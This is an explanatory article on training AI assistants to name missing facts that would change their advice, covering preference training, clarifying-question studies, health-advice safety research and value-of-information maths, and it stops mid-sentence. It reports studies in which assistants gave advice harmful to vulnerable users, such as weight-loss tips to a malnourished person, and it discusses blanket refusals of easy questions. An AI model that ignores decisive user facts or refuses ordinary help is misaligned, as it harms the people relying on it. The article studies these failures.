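# Training AI assistants to name the missing context that would change their advice

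## What does it mean for an assistant to name missing context?

In a missing-context disclosure, an assistant giving advice also says which unstated facts about the person's situation would change that advice, and how. This matters because people seldom tell an AI assistant everything that bears on their question. They leave out a prescription, a clause in a lease or an old debt, often because they do not realise that it matters. The assistant's answer may then suit most people who would ask the same question but be wrong for this person. Research on the problem has to distinguish the missing facts that should change the advice from those that would change the advice of the particular model that gave it.

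### What the assistant has to go on

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, with each piece continuing what came before. Its general knowledge comes from training on a very large body of text. Its information about the person asking comes from the context window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, defines this as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. The window holds the service operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any attached documents or images, and the results of tools such as web search. On several current Claude models, it can hold up to a million tokens, or word-pieces.

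That much room does not help with a fact that nobody supplied. A model may have thorough general knowledge of how painkillers interact with other drugs but no information about which drugs the user takes. Missing context means facts about the user's situation that are absent from everything the model has received.

Facts can also go missing after the person has supplied them. Anthropic explains in *Parametric memory and context* that when a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the Claude app has the model write a summary and continues from that. A prescription mentioned in passing an hour earlier might be left out of the summary. Memory features, by contrast, carry facts over from past conversations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave,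 now has a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

### How training shapes the answer

A model trained only on raw text learns to continue text, which doesn't necessarily make its advice useful. Developers therefore train it further, and much of this training relies on human preferences. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, describes the usual procedure. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers sampled from models, chose the one they preferred and marked how strongly they preferred it. Meta collected over a million comparisons and used them to train a reward model, a separate program that learns the pattern in the annotators' choices and can then score new answers without them. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that score well. They also reward models for answers that a program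 can verify as correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

Comparing two answers does not measure what happens to a person who follows the advice. The annotator sees the conversation up to the next reply and judges that reply. This makes it hard to give proper credit to a clarifying question, meaning one the assistant asks before or instead of answering, because its benefit arrives a turn later. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) speculates that annotators therefore favour complete answers that presume too much, though the models it discusses are now two years old. The choice of training prompts may have a similar effect. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes training models on answerable prompts with clear intentions, which would leave them little practice at noticing missing context.

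An annotator can see when an answer names missing context, but it is harder to guess whether they would reward it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, including that longer answers look more helpful and that people prefer fluent answers that happen to be wrong. A cautious answer may be welcome in a safety-critical field but annoying in casual conversation. A preference for length would reward extra caveats and a preference for confidence would penalise them, regardless of whether they bear on the person's question.

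Developers have views on what the assistant should do instead. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec covers underspecified instructions, especially when a model acts on someone's behalf and must fill in details itself while limiting side effects. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), which covers the latest revision, adds that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Both documents describe aims, so measurement is needed to find out how often assistants fail to mention a gap.

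### Underspecified and ambiguous requests

An underspecified request is clearly worded but lacks information needed to determine the best answer, whereas an ambiguous request has more than one reading. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a set of reasoning problems with one piece removed from each, illustrates the difference with an arithmetic problem. Janet had some eggs and ate one; how many does she have now? Everyone reads the question the same way, but nobody can answer it without knowing how many eggs she started with. If a question is ambiguous, each reading gives a solvable problem, and the difficulty is knowing which one the person meant.

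*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an underspecified problem in a way that also applies to advice. A problem is underspecified if its answer differs between states of affairs that are all consistent with the information supplied. If the answer is the same in all of them, it is known. For a request for advice, one can picture all the people who might have typed exactly that message. If the best recommendation is the same for every one of them, the case is determinable, and the assistant can answer without caveats however many facts are missing. Most missing facts are harmless in this way, such as the colour of someone's car when they ask which painkiller to take for a sore back.

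Terminology is not settled. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts words with several possible meanings as a type of underspecification, so results from different studies do not always concern the same thing. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long computer tasks, separates ambiguous wording from missing information. It classes missing information as outcome-critical, divergent or benign, and calls it outcome-critical when agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, consistently fail without it. That standard is stricter than advice usually meets. A request for advice often has a default answer that is right for most people, which makes the missing context easy to overlook.

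Huang and colleagues point out that ambiguity is usually visible in a request because the competing readings are there in the text, whereas underspecification "leaves no such trace". The user can rarely tell what the model lacks, and the model can answer confidently by assuming values for things it never asked about. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that when a constraint was left out of agents' instructions, their task completion rate was half a percentage point higher than with full instructions, and every one of those completed runs broke the constraint. The violations are unsurprising, since an agent cannot reliably obey a rule it never received. The completion rate is more informative because it shows that the missing constraint did not make the agents less likely to finish their tasks.

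### One question and five responses

Suppose someone with back pain asks an assistant whether to take ibuprofen but does not mention that they take warfarin, a blood thinner.

Yes is a reasonable answer for most people who might send this message. The NHS, Britain's public health service, says that most adults can take ibuprofen. Among the exceptions are people on blood thinners (anticoagulants), whom the NHS advises to take paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) if they need pain relief. Ibuprofen can injure the lining of the gut, and an anticoagulant makes any bleeding harder to stop. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* reviews a Danish study in which patients on anticoagulants who also took drugs of this type had about twice the risk of bleeding in the gut. Whether the person takes a blood thinner is therefore a decisive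 fact, meaning a missing fact for which at least one plausible value would change the best recommendation.

The assistant has at least five ways to respond.

| Response | Example wording | If the person takes warfarin | If the person takes no other medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent answer | "Yes, ibuprofen is a reasonable choice for back pain." | Takes a risky combination without warning | Gets the right answer at once |
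| Generic caution | The same, with "See a doctor if you have any concerns." | Has no concerns, so takes the risky combination | Gets the right answer and a spare sentence |
| Refusal | "I can't advise on medicines." | Gets no bad advice, but no warning either | Gets no help with an easy question |
| Clarifying question | "Do you take any other medicines, such as a blood thinner?" | Gets the right answer after replying | Gets the right answer after replying |
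| Disclosure | "Ibuprofen suits most adults. If you take a blood thinner such as warfarin or apixaban, don't take it; use paracetamol instead." | Learns at once that the advice reverses | Gets the right answer at once |

A generic caution resembles a disclosure of missing context, but it is boilerplate, too general to carry any information about the request. "See a doctor if you have any concerns" would fit a question about a rash, a cough or a new exercise routine equally well. It also helps only if the person already has the worry that the assistant should have raised.

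*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research a question and write up the answer, sorts responses to underspecified queries into three classes. The agent may answer without recognising the gap, recognise it and proceed on a stated assumption, or ask the user about it. A stated assumption falls just short of a disclosure. A person on warfarin who reads "Assuming you take no other medicines, ibuprofen is fine" can tell that the advice doesn't apply to them, but still has to work out what their own advice would be.

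Asking the user is sometimes the right choice, but it can take many questions when more than one fact could matter. Huang and colleagues describe a guessing game in which the animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. One question about gills is enough to identify the shark, but if the animal is a penguin, the player needs three answers to exclude the rest. The ibuprofen request is similar. A single "yes, I take warfarin" would reverse the advice, while a safe "go ahead" would need a series of answers about allergies, other painkillers and so on. Being asked for all of them would frustrate someone with a sore back. With a conditional sentence, the assistant lets the person, who already has the answers, do the checking. This works only if they read the sentence and recognise their own tablets in it, so where a mistake would be grave, an assistant might sensibly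 advise and ask in the same reply.

### What a good disclosure contains

The ibuprofen disclosure has three parts. The first is the missing fact, whether the person takes a blood thinner. The second is the answer that would change the advice, which is that they do, along with the names of common blood thinners so that they can recognise theirs. The third is the changed advice, which is to take paracetamol instead of ibuprofen.

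The sentence loses most of its use if any one part is missing. "Your other medicines may be relevant" names the fact too loosely for the reader to know whether a daily antihistamine counts. "This may not apply if you take warfarin" gives the value but not the change, so a reader could take it to mean a smaller dose, a doctor's appointment, or nothing much. Some facts need a threshold instead of a yes or no, as the replacement advice in this example does. According to the NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, paracetamol is safe with warfarin, but taking more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours for longer than a few days may make the blood clot more slowly.

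So an assistant has to limit how much missing context it names. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* lists seven groups of drugs that people should mention to a doctor before they start on ibuprofen, among them steroids, certain antidepressants and medicines for high blood pressure and diabetes. An assistant that recited the whole list would be repeating the leaflet in the packet, which people often skip. Whether a fact is worth naming depends on how likely it is and how much harm would follow from ignoring it. Decision theorists combine the two in the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before deciding.

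### Correctness and faithfulness

"If you take a blood thinner, don't take ibuprofen" can be true in two senses. It is correct as a claim about medicine if taking a blood thinner should change the advice, which a pharmacist or a clinical guideline can confirm. It is also a faithful explanation of the assistant's advice if this model would have advised something else had it been told about the blood thinner. A pharmacist can't confirm that, because it depends on how the model behaves when the input changes.

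The re-asking test checks faithfulness directly. The tester adds the fact to the request, asks again in a fresh conversation and sees whether the advice changes. Suppose the tester writes "I take warfarin and my back hurts; should I take ibuprofen?" and the model again recommends ibuprofen. Its earlier warning about blood thinners was correct but didn't predict its own advice. This could easily happen, because much medical writing about ibuprofen includes that warning, and a model could repeat it even if the fact has less influence on its recommendation.

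A disclosure can also be faithful but wrong. Suppose the model writes, "If you have already taken paracetamol today, don't take ibuprofen", and does advise against ibuprofen whenever a tester adds that fact. The model has described its own behaviour accurately, but the advice is wrong, since the NHS considers it safe to take the two together. Someone in pain who followed it would go without a second painkiller for no reason.

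This split also appears in the wider literature on explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that an explanation may faithfully reflect how a model reached an incorrect answer, and that a convincing explanation may misstate what influenced the answer. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) adds that an explanation must be judged against something definite, such as the decision logic of a model or the evidence and expert knowledge of a field. Readers cannot tell from the wording of a disclosure which standard it meets. For example, the warfarin warning sounds right to anyone who knows a little medicine, even if the model that gives it would ignore the warfarin.

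Many researchers expect a faithful explanation to do more than match the model's behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the term for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical standard, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the accompanying test, an observer sees the model's answer, with and without the explanation, and predicts the model's output on a slightly altered question. This test suits disclosures well because a disclosure is already a prediction about an altered question, and it can be checked without knowing what happened inside the model.

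A disclosure can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. A reply that names only the blood thinner implies that no other missing fact matters as much. That implication is incorrect for a person who once had an allergic reaction to ibuprofen, even if what the reply says about warfarin is right. The implication would be unfaithful if the same model also switched to paracetamol whenever someone said they were seventy, but its reply never mentioned age. A tester who re-asked only about the blood thinner would miss this, so they would also have to try facts that the model did not name.

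## How often do assistants advise without the facts they need?

When a request lacks something the answer depends on, AI assistants rarely ask for it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant lacked critical information, and that language models asked a clarifying question in fewer than 11% of such cases. The amount of bad advice that results is harder to establish, because it depends on what "critical" means and on who was asking.

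### What counted as critical

Zhang and colleagues do not explain who judged the 5,000 queries, or by what rule. Their closest definition comes from VagueBench, a set of test queries built from a pool of about 100,000. They told a language model to accept a query as complete only if a competent assistant could answer it well without asking anything. "Help me write an email", with no recipient or subject, would fail. After they removed greetings, fragments and unsafe content, about half of the remaining queries had too little detail to use. This is close to the headline figure of "over half", but they do not connect the two. Some queries are also short because they need no more detail.

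By that rule, a missing detail is critical if the answer would be noticeably better with it. The test for a decisive fact is stricter, because the fact must be able to change the best recommendation. An assistant that doesn't know who an email is for can leave a blank for the name, but one that doesn't know about a warfarin prescription may recommend a dangerous combination. The share of queries that lack a decisive fact could therefore be well below half.

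The 11% figure matches the highest rate on VagueBench. Researchers took 250 complete queries from real users and made two incomplete versions of each. The first removed the words that showed what the person wanted, and the second also removed most of the details. A request for a Japanese restaurant in downtown Palo Alto, suitable for a business dinner at about $120 a person and ideally with a private room, became "Palo Alto Japanese food". On the second version, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%. Four open models did so between 1.2% and 3.6% of the time.

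These rates show how rarely models ask instead of answering, but not how rarely they mention missing context, because the scoring counted any reply with substantive advice as an answer, even if it ended with a question. An assistant that recommended three restaurants and then asked about the budget would count as not asking, as would one that wrote the ibuprofen disclosure.

A question may not always have been the right response, either. Two graduate students judged 100 of the vague queries and thought nearly all of them warranted one, but they could also see the complete queries, which made missing details such as the private room easy to notice. An assistant that sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food" might sensibly list a few good places.

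### The same advice for different people

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examined whether users are worse off when an assistant lacks context, which a count of unasked questions doesn't show. The study kept the advice fixed and varied the person receiving it. The researchers used Reddit posts to develop questions about health and money that anyone might ask, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Healthcare and financial advice professionals invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on debt, illness, isolation and similar burdens. A language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without any information about the user and then with a client's profile.

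Without a profile, the answers averaged about 5 ("safe"). With a profile, the same answers scored between 5 and 6 for clients with low vulnerability but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for those with high vulnerability. For the middle group, the financial advice scored about the same as without a profile, and the health advice scored up to a point lower.

One of the invented clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating a bit less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every fortnight, habits that could trigger a relapse. It mentioned the decisive fact, a history of disordered eating, only in its last line, which listed it with pregnancy and various medical conditions as a reason to check with a healthcare professional. It did not include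 the advice this client needed, which was not to follow the plan.

The second published case is less convincing. A delivery driver with no savings and $3,500 of high-interest credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues fault the assistant for suggesting a savings account, where the money would earn much less than the debt costs. But the assistant suggested the account as a place to keep the money while deciding. It then recommended paying off any debt with an interest rate above about 7% or 8%, although it listed an emergency fund first, and it ended by inviting the driver to share details of such debts.

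The drop may also be overstated. The judge's instructions for rating with a profile allowed a score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for those with strong resources. That rule could account for up to half of a two-point drop. Kempermann and colleagues also did not check the judge's ratings against those of human experts.

To test whether people would supply the important facts themselves, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question. One version used the facts that professionals had ranked as most relevant to safe advice, and another used those that regular users of AI said they would be most likely to mention. The choice of list made no significant difference, largely because the rankings agreed. On average, the two lists of five shared 4.5 facts in health and 3.75 in finance.

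Extra facts helped the most vulnerable clients, whose scores rose from about 3 to almost 4. In finance, five facts reduced the gap between the ratings with and without a profile from just under two points to less than one, and the judge's one-point rule could explain what remained. In health, the remaining gap was 1.3 to 1.4 points, which is more than the rule alone can explain. Real users might also disclose less, since people who say in a survey that they would mention their debts may not do so when they type a question.

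The professionals did not always agree on which facts matter. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, the ten who considered debt management reached 0.84, while the ten who considered drinking and other risky habits reached only 0.15. So for some subjects there may be no agreed list of facts to grade an assistant against.

### Real health conversations

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied real people instead of invented clients. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whose donated chat histories contained 15,555 conversations about health between December 2022 and February 2026. A judge model scored the replies using the rubric of Kempermann and colleagues, and each conversation received the score of its worst reply. When no user profile was provided, the share of high-risk conversations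 (those scoring 3 or less) ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one. In one, ChatGPT offered to manage weight gain for a severely malnourished user without suggesting that they see a doctor.

The researchers then built a profile of each user from details they had revealed in earlier conversations, such as chronic illnesses, habits and family circumstances. In the 5,657 conversations where this was possible, adding the profiles raised the high-risk share from 29.3% to 44.9%. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk, while in each country fewer than 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk.

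Fitness coaching had looked like one of the safest subjects, but its high-risk share rose the most, by 26 to 30 percentage points. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises to someone who wanted to tone their muscles. The user had undergone surgery on the small intestine, so the exercises could cause a hernia. Without that history, the advice seemed ordinary, with a small risk of injury from poor form.

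The rubric again let the judge take off a point for vulnerable users. To check whether this rule caused the result, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the component scores for likelihood of harm, severity of harm and adequacy of safeguards, which were defined the same way in both rounds. All three moved towards greater risk in all four countries, so the one-point rule is unlikely to be the main cause. A judge might still become more cautious whenever it reads a medical history, relevant or not. One way to test this would be to give it a different user's profile.

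These figures also combine facts that ChatGPT lacked with facts that it failed to use. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, users had usually already disclosed the relevant condition, in the same conversation or an earlier one. If a mention of a stomach ulcer is still in the context window, the assistant should adjust its advice to account for the ulcer rather than add a conditional sentence about ulcers. If the user mentioned it in a different chat last month, the assistant may not have access to it.

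Before any profiles were added, the high-risk share rose with each main release from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, for example from 10.9% to 28.9% in India. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though the data for that model there cover relatively few conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less and answer more, but they cannot fully separate the effect of the model from that of the date. Their participants were crowdworkers who agreed to share their histories for pay, so the rates do not represent whole countries.

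### Recognising a gap without acting on it

Models often don't ask for clarification even when they can recognize that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gave ten models the same 1,000 factual questions twice, once to answer and once to judge whether each was ambiguous. Of these questions, 575 had several possible answers, such as "Who played Annie?", which depends on the version of the film. When asked to judge, nine of the ten models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them when answering.

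That looks like a large gap between knowledge and behaviour, but the models also flagged many questions that were perfectly clear.

| Model | Ambiguous questions flagged | Clear questions flagged | Ambiguous questions that prompted a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
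| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell the two groups apart, and it seems to have found ambiguity mainly because the prompt told it to look for some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 distinguished them to a useful degree but almost never asked, perhaps partly because Su and Cardie told the models to answer the question directly. All of these models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's assistants.

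Su and Cardie then supplied Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on the clear ones, but most models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. When judging ambiguity, GPT-4o flagged 62% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80%, though a few models flagged more than before. Su and Cardie think the passages lead models to assume the question has an answer. This would be a problem in an assistant that searches the web before giving advice, since web pages rarely contain the missing facts about the user.

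### Does training explain the silence?

Su and Cardie blame training that rewards direct answers, and Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but neither team tested it.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test. The researchers measured how often models hold back a definite answer when a question does not support one. For example, someone might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A caveat or a partial answer counted as holding back, so naming the missing context could count too. The researchers then compared saved versions of Tülu 3, an open model, after each stage of its training.

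Training made the model better at holding back overall, but worse on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. The sharp drop on those questions came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few such questions. A later stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, also made the model less likely to hold back. Extra training for reasoning, which teaches models to write out their working before they answer, had the same effect. Two models with this training held back 24% less on average than their counterparts without it, and sometimes expressed uncertainty in the working before giving a definite answer.

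The evidence supports blaming training, but not only its rewards. If the examples the model imitates are also at fault, developers would have to change them, because a better reward would come only after the model had learned from them. But Tülu 3 is only one series of models, and developers' methods have changed since.

Preference training can also push a model in the opposite direction. *It Depends* (2025), a study of unclear references in conversation, found that training a model on preferred responses that included clarifications shifted its replies strongly towards clarifying and hedging. The study recommends adding more examples of direct answers to correct this. The direction of the shift seems to depend on which responses the preference data favour.

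Getting a model to ask more questions is fairly easy, but teaching it when to ask is harder. Zhang and colleagues added a short instruction that allowed Qwen3.5-27B to ask a question when necessary. Its rate of asking rose from about 2% to between 38% and 47% on the two sets of vague queries, which they take as proof of a suppressed ability. But the same instruction made the model ask on 43% of the complete queries, so it asked more often without becoming much better at telling vague queries from complete ones. It could tell them apart well only after training on simulated dialogues, when it asked on about 90% of vague queries and 5% of complete ones.

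### The case for answering at once

Annotators who prefer direct answers may want what most users want. Suppose 98 of every 100 people who ask about ibuprofen can safely take it. An annotator who imagines a typical user will prefer a plain yes to a clarifying question, and the plain yes is better for that user, but the annotator hasn't considered the two people at risk. The benefit to typical users is a good reason not to ask every time. It is a weaker reason not to mention the missing facts at all, since an assistant can mention them without delaying its answer.

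Some researchers now take the number of turns into account when scoring models. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) rewards models for resolving the user's question and penalises them for long exchanges. K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate but a strongly negative score, because it took too many turns. GPT-4.1, which does no extended reasoning, came close to the best possible score. Such results depend on how heavily the designers penalise each turn, and a sensible penalty for a restaurant recommendation would be too high for advice about a drug dose.

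People may not mind answering a question or two before getting advice. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them answered two short questions before the assistant replied, and they reported feeling better understood and more satisfied. But the participants were paid to work through invented scenarios, so they may have been more patient than someone in pain who wants to know which painkiller to take.

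The questions also made people less careful. Participants who had answered them spent less time checking the reply and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement stated in the scenario. They were especially likely to accept a mistake about something the questions had covered. Someone who has just told an assistant about their blood thinner might likewise assume it has accounted for everything to do with their medicines.

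## How is the value of a missing fact calculated?

In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate the value of information. They take how well someone can expect to do by learning the missing fact before deciding, then subtract how well that person can expect to do by deciding now.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains two versions of the definition from the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer measured the difference that information makes to expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Ronald Howard measured the most someone should pay for the information. In a 1966 paper, he calculated what a construction company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid for a contract. Advice rarely has a price in money, so work on AI assistants mostly follows Raiffa and Schlaifer.

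### Deciding now and deciding later

Suppose again that someone with back pain asks about ibuprofen and doesn't say whether they take a blood thinner. The calculation uses a list of choices, a probability for each possible situation and a utility for each outcome. The numbers in this example are made up. Ibuprofen has a utility of 10 for someone who takes no blood thinner and −90 for someone who does. Paracetamol relieves the pain less well, but has a utility of 6 for both groups. Of every 100 people who send this message, three take a blood thinner.

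An assistant that decides now has to choose one drug for all 100. Ibuprofen's expected utility, its average over all of them, is 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × (−90) = 7.0. Paracetamol's is 6, so ibuprofen is the better choice and the best expected utility now is 7.0.

If the assistant learns the fact first, each person gets the drug that suits them. Out of 100 people, 97 take ibuprofen and three take paracetamol, so the expected utility is 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 6 = 9.88. Without the fact, the expected utility is 7.0, so the fact is worth 9.88 − 7.0 = 2.88.

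Let *a* be a choice, *s* a possible situation, U(a, s) the utility of that choice in that situation, and *x* a possible answer about the missing fact.

Best expected utility now = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

Expected best utility after learning = Σₓ P(x) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) U(a, s)

Value of information = expected best utility after learning − best expected utility now

The two expressions differ in the order of the steps. To decide now, the assistant averages each choice's value over the situations and then picks the choice with the highest average. To decide later, it picks the best choice for each answer and then averages the values of those choices over the answers.

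All of the 2.88 comes from the three people whose drug changes. Each of them goes from −90 to 6, a gain of 96, and 0.03 × 96 = 2.88. The other 97 take ibuprofen either way and gain nothing. So the value of a missing fact is the chance that it changes the advice, multiplied by the average gain when it does.

The value also depends on how common blood thinners are among the people asking.

| Share on a blood thinner | Best choice without asking | Expected utility now | Expected utility after learning | Value of the fact |
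|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Ibuprofen | 9.90 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| 1% | Ibuprofen | 9.00 | 9.96 | 0.96 |
| 3% | Ibuprofen | 7.00 | 9.88 | 2.88 |
| 4% | Either | 6.00 | 9.84 | 3.84 |
| 10% | Paracetamol | 6.00 | 9.60 | 3.60 |
| 50% | Paracetamol | 6.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |

The value is highest at 4%, where the two drugs are equally good choices. This is a simple case of what doctors call a treatment threshold. Above 4%, an assistant that doesn't know whether someone takes a blood thinner should recommend paracetamol to everyone. The fact is still valuable, but now because it lets most people switch to the better painkiller. The disclosure should change to something like "Take paracetamol, unless you're sure that you don't take a blood thinner."

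If 3% of people are on a blood thinner, a clarifying question is worthwhile when the trouble of answering it takes away less than 2.88. A disclosure can achieve the same 9.88 without a reply if everyone on a blood thinner reads it and acts on it. If only half of them do, the gain is 1.44 instead of 2.88. That may still be worthwhile, since everyone else only has to read one more sentence.

### When the answer may be wrong

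Perfect information settles every relevant unknown. A lecture in the University of Illinois' *Techniques for Engineering Decisions* compares the source of such information to a clairvoyant whose forecasts are always correct. Partial perfect information settles one unknown and leaves the others open, as when an assistant learns whether a person takes a blood thinner but not whether they have had a stomach ulcer. Sample information is evidence that may mislead, such as a laboratory test or a person's account of their medicines.

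A user's answer is usually sample information, meaning it can be wrong. Suppose that one in three people on a blood thinner doesn't realise their tablets are blood thinners and answers no. The question then changes the drug for two people in 100 instead of three, so its value falls from 2.88 to 0.02 × 96 = 1.92. Naming warfarin and apixaban in the question would recover some of the lost value.

Free information never has a negative value for someone who makes the best use of it, because they can always ignore it. The philosopher Janina Hosiasson proved a version of this in 1931. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues prove it for AI assistants in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), assuming that the assistant has the same choices before and after the user answers its question and picks the best of them each time. They also show that an answer is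 worth nothing to an assistant that would act the same way whatever the answer was.

A real model may not make the best use of what it learns. Suppose a model switches to paracetamol only half the time when someone mentions warfarin. For that model, the fact is worth 1.44, but a pharmacist could get 2.88 from it. Another model might become so cautious when anyone mentions medicines that it recommends paracetamol even to people who say they take no blood thinner. Its expected utility would fall from 7.0 to 6, so asking would do harm.

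The formula shows how much a fact should matter to the advice when it uses the best choice for each answer. It can also use the choices a particular model makes, which a tester can find by re-asking the model, to show how much users would gain or lose if that model learned the fact. This second value can be low even when the fact changes the model's advice, because good and bad changes can cancel out.

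### Information gain

Some methods choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, whether or not the answer affects a decision. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure for scientific experiments in 1956. For a yes-or-no fact with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and approaches zero as one becomes certain.

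Measured by information gain, the blood thinner looks unimportant. With only a 3% chance that the user takes one, the assistant is already fairly sure the answer is no, and finding out for certain gains only about 0.19 bits. Suppose half the people asking have ibuprofen tablets at home and half have capsules. Learning which they have gains a full bit, about five times as much, but the value of that information is 0 because the advice is the same for both groups. The value for the blood thinner is 2.88. An assistant that chose its questions by information gain would ask about tablets or capsules before asking about the blood thinner.

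Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the only reward is for assigning a high probability to the truth. Information gain works well when the task is to identify something and all mistakes are equally bad, as in a guessing game. Advice is different because some mistakes do far more harm than others and many unknowns are harmless.

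Information gain can still be a useful guide when most of the unknown details matter. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used it to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of an agent. The agent handled simulated requests to a shop or an airline, and the small model could step in after each of its actions. Its reward was the change in the average log-probability that it gave to each token of the user's true goal:

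Reward = (1/L) log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − (1/L) log P(goal | conversation)

Here L is the length of the goal in tokens. A question that drew out nothing new earned about zero, the same as not asking. In one comparison, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks with no questions and 17.8% with the trained model's help. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task on average, while the untrained version asked 4.2 and brought no improvement. In tasks like these, the user's goal already leaves out most irrelevant facts, such as the format of their painkillers when they want something from an airline.

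### Why the values of facts do not add up

Two facts can each be worthless alone but valuable together. Suppose a drug has a utility of 10 unless a patient has two conditions, in which case its utility is −1. Half of patients have each condition, independently of the other. An alternative drug always has a utility of 4.

Both conditions are present in a quarter of patients, so the first drug's expected utility is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−1) = 7.25, which makes it the better choice without further information. Suppose the assistant learns about one condition. If it is absent, the drug has a utility of 10. If it is present, there is still an even chance that the other is absent, so the drug's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5. That is still more than 4, so the advice stays the same either way and, by symmetry, learning about either condition alone is worth 0.

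If the assistant learns about both conditions, it can give the alternative to the quarter of patients who have both. The expected utility rises to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5, so learning both facts is worth 1.25.

The values of two facts can also overlap. If everyone on a blood thinner had regular clotting tests and nobody else did, asking about the tests, the blood thinner or both would be worth the same 2.88. An assistant that added the two values would overestimate the value of asking about both, and one that named the two highest-scoring facts would include a second fact that added nothing.

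A list of facts ranked one at a time can contain duplicates and miss combinations that matter. The re-asking test has the same problem when a tester adds only one fact to each request. Testing every pair takes much more work, since 20 possible facts make 190 pairs, and larger groups are possible too. Once someone has found a combination, a disclosure can easily cover it, as in "If you have both of these conditions, use the other drug."

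### From help forums to language models

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied this approach to clarifying questions. They studied StackExchange, a network of sites where people ask for technical help and others often ask for missing details before answering. In their example, someone wants help with a setting on Ubuntu, an operating system. Asking which version they have is useful. Asking who made their wifi card is unlikely to help, and asking whether they have one exact version is too narrow, because a "no" reveals little.

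Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 posts, each with a question that someone had asked about it and the author's answer. For a new post, their program found the ten most similar posts and took the questions from those as candidates. It then scored each candidate by averaging over the possible answers:

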